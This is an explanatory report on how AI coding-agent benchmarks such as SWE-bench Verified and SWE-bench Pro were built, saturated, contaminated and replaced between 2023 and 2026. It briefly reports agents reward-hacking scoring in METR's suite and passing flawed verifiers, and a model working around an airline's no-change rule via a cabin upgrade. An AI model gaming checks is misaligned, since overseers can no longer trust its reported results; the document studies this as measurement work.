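# How AI agent benchmarks replaced one another, 2023 to 2026, and how progress was tracked across them

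## What agent benchmarks measure and why they get replaced

An agent benchmark is a published test that uses fixed tasks and a scoring rule to measure how well an AI system does work that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or running a machine-learning experiment. The system being tested, called an *agent*, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several of these tests in a document called a model card, and outsiders read the scores as a sign of how quickly agents are improving.

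Agent benchmarks change almost as quickly as the models they test. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the model cards of 57 flagship models that seven companies released between 2024 and 2026. On a typical card, only about a third of the agent results were comparable with results for the same company's previous flagship. The rest came from a different benchmark, a different version of the same benchmark, or the same benchmark run with different software around the model.

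### One task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, consists of real problems that programmers reported and fixed in public Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of its smaller tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the program had tried to use a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

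The agent starts with the text of that report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. A language model on its own only produces text, so software called a *harness* (or "scaffold") turns that text into actions. The harness gives the model tools, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step), and runs the loop of actions and results. If the model writes a command to open a file, the harness opens the file and feeds the contents back.

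In one possible run on the SymPy task, the agent tries the example from the report and gets the same crash. It finds the function, reads it, and finds a path through the code that never sets `kern`. It edits the function, tries the example again and gets a formula back. Then it stops, and the harness saves the edits, which programmers call a patch.

Next comes the *verifier*, the tests or program that decide whether the agent completed the task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each SWE-bench task has two groups of tests, both hidden from the agent. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, this group is a single check that `kernS` turns the text from the report into the formula 2x/(x−1). The second group passes on the old code and must still pass afterward, to show that the fix didn't break anything else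 in the library. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and it gets no partial credit.

The *pass rate* is the share of task attempts that the verifier accepts. OpenAI ran its model GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked by hand, and the model passed 166 of them, a pass rate of 33.2%.

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early harness, which mainly looked up relevant code for the model, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. SWE-bench Lite is a smaller and easier selection of tasks from SWE-bench.

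### The first suites

Four sets of tasks, or *task suites*, released in the second half of 2023 set the pattern for later ones. In WebArena (July), agents ran errands on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. AgentBench (August) tested models in eight environments, including a command line, a database and a card game. SWE-bench (October) tested bug fixing. GAIA (November) consisted of questions that a person with a web browser can answer without special expertise, but only after several steps of searching, reading and calculating. Each question had one short answer that a program could check.

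### Four reasons for replacement

People stop relying on a benchmark when the best scores bunch together near the top, when some tasks turn out to be faulty, when the answers leak into training data, or when the tasks are too narrow or too short for current agents. These problems often occur together, and SWE-bench Verified had all four by early 2026.

*Saturation* occurs when the best agents score so close to the highest achievable score that the benchmark no longer separates them. Chance makes close scores even harder to separate. An agent that solves 80% of 500 tasks has a score with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points, so it could easily score three points higher or lower on another 500 tasks of the same kind. Dong and colleagues found that the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and fell into three statistically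 distinct groups. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed one group. The largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points, while the statistical test needed a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference reliably. The ranking was therefore almost meaningless, although each agent still had tasks left to solve and the ten together had solved 91%.

Faulty tasks often put a benchmark's *attainable maximum*, the highest score a capable agent could honestly get, below 100%. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting named `copy`. The developers decided that the library should show a warning, and the hidden test checks that warning word for word. An agent that has read only the user's report has practically no way to produce the same wording.

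Such faults survived the hand-checking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, the ones that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If no honest agent could pass any of the 82, the highest attainable score would be roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The 84% is a rough figure, since some of the faulty tasks were extremely hard rather than impossible, and the engineers did not audit the other 362. But it suggests that agents had much less room to improve than the 19 points between the best score and 100%.

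A verifier can also accept wrong work. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests that other researchers had written for SWE-bench Verified, and those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches. Sometimes an agent gets a task accepted by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changed or removed tasks in its own suite because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily reward-hack them. A *verified subset* is what remains of an older benchmark after people check it and remove the faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example.

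*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Companies train language models on huge amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, and the original fixes are public too. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand, which helps even those who forget the answers. Its evidence of contamination includes 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible but that its model GPT-5.2 solved. One of them, from the web framework Django, required adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later release of Django.

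So contamination can lift a model above the attainable maximum, and it is harder to notice than saturation because the scores keep rising.

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound and kept secret, they can be too narrow or too short to measure what agents can do. All of SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 Python projects. The developers who rated them for OpenAI estimated that an experienced engineer would finish 77.8% in under an hour, and more than 90% of those in the Verified subset. Such a benchmark can't measure whether an agent can do a full day's work.

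METR keeps running into this problem because it measures agents by their *time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

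Some researchers think that people retire benchmarks too readily. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls this habit "retire-and-replace" and argues against it using CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Across 20 agent runs, agents with statistically indistinguishable pass rates still differed in efficiency and reliability. Dong and colleagues found something similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks. Among six tied agents, the amount of text that the model read and wrote in a typical run varied 7.3-fold.

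Dong and colleagues also blame pass/fail scoring for much of the saturation. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which each entry earns a numerical score. On those scores, the ten best models fall into three groups. If a run instead simply passes or fails depending on whether it beats the median human contestant, all ten tie, although nearly half of all runs on the benchmark beat that human. Raising the bar to the contest winner separates the newest models into two groups, but 89% of the models from before 2026 then score zero on every task. Dong and colleagues therefore want graded scores, with credit for beating the human reference.

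This argument is good for contests but weaker for bug fixing, because graded credit needs a measurable quantity, such as running time or points. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. The case for fresh tasks still holds for suites like SWE-bench Verified.

### The succession, 2023 to 2026

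Bug-fixing benchmarks have had the longest line of successors. SWE-bench Verified replaced SWE-bench. Multi-SWE-bench extended the same kind of task to languages other than Python, and the data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. According to Dong and colleagues, the last flagship model card with a Verified score came out in April.

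Terminal-Bench was revised faster. Version 2.0 came out less than six months after the original, according to the dates on its news page, and the team called for version 3.0 tasks four months later.

Research-engineering benchmarks started with longer tasks. OpenAI built MLE-bench from past machine-learning competitions on the site Kaggle, and METR's RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems. For its first time-horizon suite, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR combined RE-Bench with HCAST, another of its own collections, and a new set of short software tasks, for a total of 170 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced the second suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon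 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

| Date | Benchmark | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Nothing |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite |
| October 2024 | MLE-bench | Nothing |
| November 2024 | RE-Bench | Nothing; METR later reused its tasks |
| March 2025 | METR's first time-horizon suite (1.0) | Nothing; it combined RE-Bench, HCAST and new short tasks |
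| April 2025 | Multi-SWE-bench | Nothing; it extended SWE-bench beyond Python |
| May 2025 | Terminal-Bench | Nothing |
| September 2025 | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified, on OpenAI's advice of February 2026 |
| November 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench |
| January 2026 | METR's time-horizon suite 1.1 | Version 1.0 |
| March 2026 (call for tasks) | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
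| November 2026 | METR's second time-horizon suite | Version 1.1 |

Most people want to know from agent benchmarks how fast agents are improving, but each new benchmark has its own scale. A 50% pass rate on SWE-bench Pro is a different achievement from 50% on SWE-bench Verified. *Agent Island* (2026), which proposes a benchmark made of games between models, notes that replacing tasks with harder ones makes it difficult to evaluate progress over time.

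## SWE-bench and its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of its 500 tasks. By July 2026 the best published score was 96.0%. Agents clearly improved a great deal, but the scores don't show by how much, because faulty tests lowered them and memorized answers raised them.

### From issue to task

Programmers on GitHub report a problem by opening an issue. Anyone with a fix can submit it as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that often includes new tests. The project's *maintainers*, the programmers who look after its code, then decide whether to merge it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks with very little human labor.

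SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. A pull request became a candidate if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it changed the project's tests. Each candidate's tests were run twice, first with only the new tests added to the old code, then with the rest of the pull request applied. A candidate became a task only if it installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

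The verifier runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, along with those that passed both before and after it, called *regression tests*. The median task has 51 regression tests. On average, the agent gets a 195-word report and a project with about 438,000 lines of code. The human fix changes only about 33 lines on average, so much of the agent's work is finding where to make the change.

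Most of the benchmark's later trouble arose because the programmers who wrote the tests were checking their own fixes and had no reason to make the tests fair to anyone else's.

Jimenez and colleagues considered contamination. Their method works on any Python project on GitHub, so they expected to keep adding issues more recent than a model's training data, though SWE-bench Verified has kept the same 500 tasks. They also compared results on older and newer tasks. When they gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. They took the small difference as a promising sign, but the scores were so low that the comparison could hardly have detected a problem.

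### What the human check removed

For its 2024 review, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers independently graded each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an issue too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 for either fault.

This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and some other problems, leaving about 539. It then kept as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take a developer more than an hour, and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Reviewers expected 196 of the final tasks to take under 15 minutes and only 45 to take over an hour.

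The filtering alone doubled the agent's score. GPT-4o, running in an open-source harness called Agentless, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A chart combining the two scores would show rapid progress even though the agent had not changed.

The filter seems to have removed tasks that were close to impossible, not just hard ones. To check whether scores rose only because the remaining tasks were easier, OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared scores within each group. Scores rose within the groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain the most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, which is easier because it has a larger share of easy tasks, scores within each group stayed about the same.

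But the filtering also removed some good tasks. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived, those tasks account for about 10.5 of its 16 points on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points would then come from rejected tasks, meaning it solved about 8% of them. If every rejected task had been impossible, its score on the surviving tasks would have been about 50%. These estimates are rough because OpenAI ran each test only once and favored long tasks when it picked the final 500. OpenAI itself called the filtering probably overzealous.

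### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench when a simple search tool chose which files it saw. By August 2024, the top agent on the public leaderboard had reached 20%. The later scores in the table are all for SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5*. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

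| Date | Agent | Task suite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with file search | SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Best on the public leaderboard | SWE-bench | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best published score | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% |
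| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 96.0% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five attempts at the whole suite, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic reported the score in the text but left it out of the summary table, which starts with SWE-bench Pro. Dong and colleagues dated the last system card for a flagship model with a Verified score to April 2026, but Anthropic was still publishing such scores in July.

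The companies chose their own harnesses and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The jump from 80.9% to 96.0% in eight months is far too big for those choices to explain, and it happened around and after the time OpenAI declared the benchmark finished.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved reliably, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

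Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes that weren't written in a particular way. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for features the description never mentioned. The remaining 7 faulty tasks (5.1%) had various other problems.

One of the narrow cases is `pylint-4551`. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of it. A user complained that the program ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the user's report doesn't mention, and the hidden tests load that function by name. If an agent corrects the diagrams but gives its function a different name, the test file won't load.

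The wide case is `sympy-18199`, about the SymPy function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division by *p*. A user reported that it missed the answer 0. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0 to the fifth power both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The pull request that fixed this also dealt with two other issues. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only the missing 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

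Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. They weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, and they had to spot unfairness by reading. The engineers in 2026 had a much better clue to unfairness, because they started from tasks that a strong model, o3, kept failing. But o3 would tend to pass tests that are too lenient, so those tasks would never reach the reviewers.

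### How OpenAI probed for memorized answers

OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, human-written fix and tests. It could take up to 15 turns, rewording its questions or writing the first words of the other model's reply to steer it. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific knowledge the reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away, and people reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

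All three models could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from another Django report and wrote the fix, including a condition about passwords that wasn't in the excerpt.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model reproduced from memory, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the human fix deleted those lines from the old code, which every agent receives at the start of the task. The example therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized Astropy's code, but not necessarily the solution.

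The probe also has limits that affect all of the results. OpenAI published examples of memorized tasks, but not the share that each model had memorized. It left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and get the top scores. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not use it while working on a bug, so the probe can't measure how many points contamination added. The best evidence on that is still the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. They are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained over the previous six months.

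### Scores above the ceiling

The roughly 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the suite, so the ceiling for an agent that fails all of them is 83.6%.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, failing about 95 tasks. If those included all 82 faulty tasks, it had only about 13 sound tasks left to solve, which would explain why progress had slowed. OpenAI doesn't state whether the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were among the 82. If they were, a model with the same knowledge could solve at most 449 tasks, or 89.8%.

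Scores then passed both numbers. Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0% and fails 20 tasks in an average run. Even if all 20 are among the 82 faulty tasks, it passes the other 62.

A model could pass some of these tasks without having memorized the answers. Some of the faulty tasks were only extremely difficult, so better models may have solved them. An agent that fixes everything wrong with `nthroot_mod`, not just the missing 0, would pass the wide tests. But to reach 62 passes, Opus 5 must have passed at least 29 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests, even if it passed all 26 with wide tests and all 7 with other faults. In the tasks with narrow tests, the verifier checks for details that the description leaves out. Some of those details are guessable. For example, the file that `pylint-4551` tests already has a function named `get_visibility`, and a model might well name the new one `get_annotation` to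 match. But guessing right on 29 or more such tasks seems unlikely, and memory is the more natural explanation for at least some of the passes.

This doesn't mean the improvement since 2025 is fake. An agent needs to be very good to reach 96%, because it has to solve nearly all of the sound tasks as well. But the scores can't show how much better it is than an agent at 85%.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

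Tests can reject good patches, but they can also pass patches that a project's maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether people would accept the patches that pass. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the reviewers which patches came from an AI.

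Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR measured how strict these four were by mixing in 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every score by that rate, so an agent whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents' scores averaged 24.2 points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many of the failures were now working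 patches with poor code rather than patches that failed the tests.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a single strict reviewer could greatly affect the average. Some reviewers may also have recognized fixes that their own project had merged, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

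The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also fix many of the complaints about style. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against reading a 60% score as "solves 60% of real issues", not as proof that agents can't write acceptable code.

The study is much less informative about the speed of progress. Scores based on maintainers' judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

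An agent's time horizon also depends on whether the tests or the maintainers judge its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are uncertain because so few SWE-bench tasks are long, but METR considers the large gap between them reliable.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so it's unclear how the agents that score 95% or more would do under maintainer review. Such review would at least leave room for improvement on the same 500 tasks again, but it would take hours of paid expert time for each new model, whereas the tests run automatically.

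### Repairs to other benchmarks

OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, also has a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. The two names are easy to confuse, and in February 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". Leading models soon reached similar, high scores on the repaired version. In R&D World's June table, five of them score between 78.7% and 85.4%, and Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 instead reports results on a new suite, OSWorld 2.0, where Fable 5 scores 66.1% and Opus 4.8 scores 55.7%, a lead of 10.4 points.

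A new version of a benchmark can still score answers unfairly. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents handle customer requests, such as changes to airline bookings. In one task, the airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, and only a refusal counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the customer to a better cabin and then changed the flights. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which calls this solution legitimate. As with `pylint-4551`, the scoring rule accepts one good answer and rejects another.

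Some repairs don't need people. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program using only its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic ran the original programs through the hidden tests and dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original scored below 90%. This check takes little work and catches unreliable tests, but it would not have caught the fault in `pylint-4551`, where the original fix passes every test.

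### Keeping the benchmark or dropping it

OpenAI argued in February 2026 that better scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected better programming, and it asked other companies to stop publishing them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

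One argument for keeping SWE-bench Verified is that its faults are well documented. Another is that it has scores on the same 500 tasks from August 2024 to July 2026, so readers can compare GPT-4o directly with Claude Opus 5. Newer suites allow that comparison only if someone runs the old models on them.

Anthropic was the most prominent company to keep reporting the scores. In November 2025, its *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* opened with a SWE-bench Verified chart. Anthropic agrees that contamination exists but doesn't think it explains the gains. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, a Claude model reads each patch and estimates the probability that it came from memory. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce don't count. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported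 that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held up after it excluded every problem with signs of memorization.

This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't make the scores themselves reliable. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, points out that Anthropic still published the full score and didn't reveal which problems it had flagged. The screening may also miss the most useful kind of memory. When GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter named `edit_only`, it needed only the name and could write the rest of the patch from scratch, leaving no copied code for a checker to find.

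Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that people could keep using leaderboards if each one came with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of checks for faulty tasks and leaks, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

For SWE-bench Verified, that second score would come too late to help compare frontier models. Removing the 82 faulty tasks leaves 418. Claude Opus 5 must solve at least 398 of them, or 95%, because it fails only 20 tasks on the full benchmark. o3 could already solve 362 of the 418 consistently, which leaves 56 tasks that were both sound and difficult for a model from 2025. If an agent solved half of those 56, its score would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The cleaned-up benchmark could still be useful for small or cheap models that fail many of the easier tasks.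 Companies now compare their strongest models on other benchmarks. When Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a new model in November 2026, its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight models on five benchmarks, none of which was SWE-bench Verified.

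## Multilingual suites and SWE-bench Pro

All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified involve Python code, and about a third require changing only one or two lines. In April 2025, three teams released suites that cover other programming languages. In September 2025, Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in four languages and uses code that Scale AI hoped would stay out of training data. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

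### Three suites beyond Python

The makers of all three suites kept SWE-bench's recipe and differed mainly in how they got rid of bad tasks.

Multi-SWE-bench covers Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. According to *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 68 annotators reviewed 2,456 candidate tasks and kept 1,632. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference adds Python and has 2,132 tasks. The 500 additional tasks are probably those in SWE-bench Verified, which is the same size. In September 2025 the team added hints to every task describing the new variables in the tests and the human fix, according to the *Multi-SWE-bench* project page. Hints like these help with faults such as the unstated function name in `pylint-4551`, but they also make the tasks easier, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

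SWE-bench Multilingual is deliberately small so that people can run it quickly. It first appeared in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a paper about making training data for coding agents. Kabir Khandpur built it with the SWE-bench team, collecting 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages: C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Khandpur started from the most popular projects on GitHub and dropped about 30% of them because they wouldn't build locally or took too long to build or test.

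Khandpur then rejected a task if the report was too vague, if the developers' fix differed from the one the report proposed, if the pull request dealt with several issues, or if the tests would fail valid solutions, for example by checking for an exact error message. These rules would have kept out several of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including `sympy-18199`, whose pull request covered three issues. Khandpur also ran the tests for every remaining task by hand.

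Amazon's *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) started with 377,300 pull requests and ended with 2,110 tasks from 21 projects: 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. It excludes every project that SWE-bench uses, as well as tasks whose tests check new files created by the human fix, since an agent can't guess what to call those files. Rashid, Bock and colleagues relied on automatic filters more than Khandpur did, and used a language model to sort the tasks into bug fixes, feature requests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

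Amazon has since released a verified subset of SWE-PolyBench. Its description lists 394 tasks in total, but its counts for the four languages add up to 382.

### Scores in Python and other languages

Agents did better on Python than on the other languages in all three comparisons. OpenHands and SWE-agent, in the table below, are open-source harnesses.

| Suite | Agent | Python | Other languages |
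|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands | 52.2% | Java 21.9%, TypeScript 2.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 63% (on SWE-bench Verified) | 43% over nine languages |
| SWE-PolyBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 24.1% | Java 16.4%, TypeScript 10.2%, JavaScript 6.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 53.5% of the Java tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual but 21.9% of those in Multi-SWE-bench. It solved 34.9% of Khandpur's JavaScript and TypeScript tasks but 2.2% of the TypeScript tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. The harnesses also differed, but such large gaps within one language suggest that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the language.

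Khandpur's results by language are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on Rust (58.1%) and worst on C and C++ (28.6%), but each group has only 42 or 43 tasks, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. Some projects were much harder than others. The agent solved all five tasks from Nushell, a command-line program written in Rust, but only two of the 14 from Caddy, a web server written in Go.

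SWE-PolyBench offers the fairest comparison between languages, because its Python tasks went through the same filters as the rest. The size of the fixes doesn't explain the gap, since SWE-agent solved a much larger share of the Java tasks than of the JavaScript tasks, even though Java fixes change 3.6 files on average and JavaScript fixes only 2.2. The harness explains some of it. On the leaderboard on Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench* page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 24.1% of the Python tasks in both SWE-agent and another harness, Aider, but its JavaScript score is 6.5% in SWE-agent and 12.6% in Aider. Khandpur points out that many open-source harnesses had built-in support for Python and little for other languages.

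The strongest models score almost as high on SWE-bench Multilingual as on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 92.2% on Multilingual, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that collects figures from Anthropic's system cards. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page lists 89.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The latter score leaves about ten of the 300 tasks unsolved, so this suite is also close to saturation. This is unsurprising, since the median human fix in the suite changes just 10 lines.

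The other two suites have fewer recent scores. IBM Research's *IBM’s software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java* reports that an IBM agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the Java category of Multi-SWE-bench with 33%. The best entry on Amazon's leaderboard, from April 2025, is the company's own agent, Amazon Q, with 22.6% overall.

### How Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro

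SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, which Scale AI divided into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licenses | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects with copyleft licenses | Only Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Only Scale AI, which publishes the scores |

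A copyleft license, such as the GPL, lets anyone use a program's code but requires anyone who distributes a program built on it to release that program under the same terms. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, reasoned that companies would keep such code out of the training data for their commercial models to avoid legal trouble. This protects the public part only weakly, because the code and its fixes are on the open web and a license doesn't stop a program from collecting them. Private code is much safer, and Scale AI can use the held-out part to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks.

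SWE-bench Pro's tasks require larger changes than SWE-bench's, with the average human fix changing 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues excluded changes of ten lines or fewer. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so a model can't get a high score by being good at a single project. The public tasks use Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

Scale AI also tried to fix the main fault of the older benchmarks, which was that their tests demanded details missing from the problem descriptions. People rewrote each description and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Each task also includes the names of any functions the tests load.

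One example task, from the Internet Archive's Open Library project to create a web page for every published book, is to add Google Books as a source of information about books. The requirements include a function named `stage_from_google_books` in the file `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one result. An agent that solves the problem but picks another function name has therefore missed a stated requirement.

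These additions raised scores substantially. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with them and 8.4% with only the problem description. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions when agents don't know what the tests require. But the requirements also give an agent a lot of guidance on how to build the feature, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setup tests whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can work out what a vague request means.

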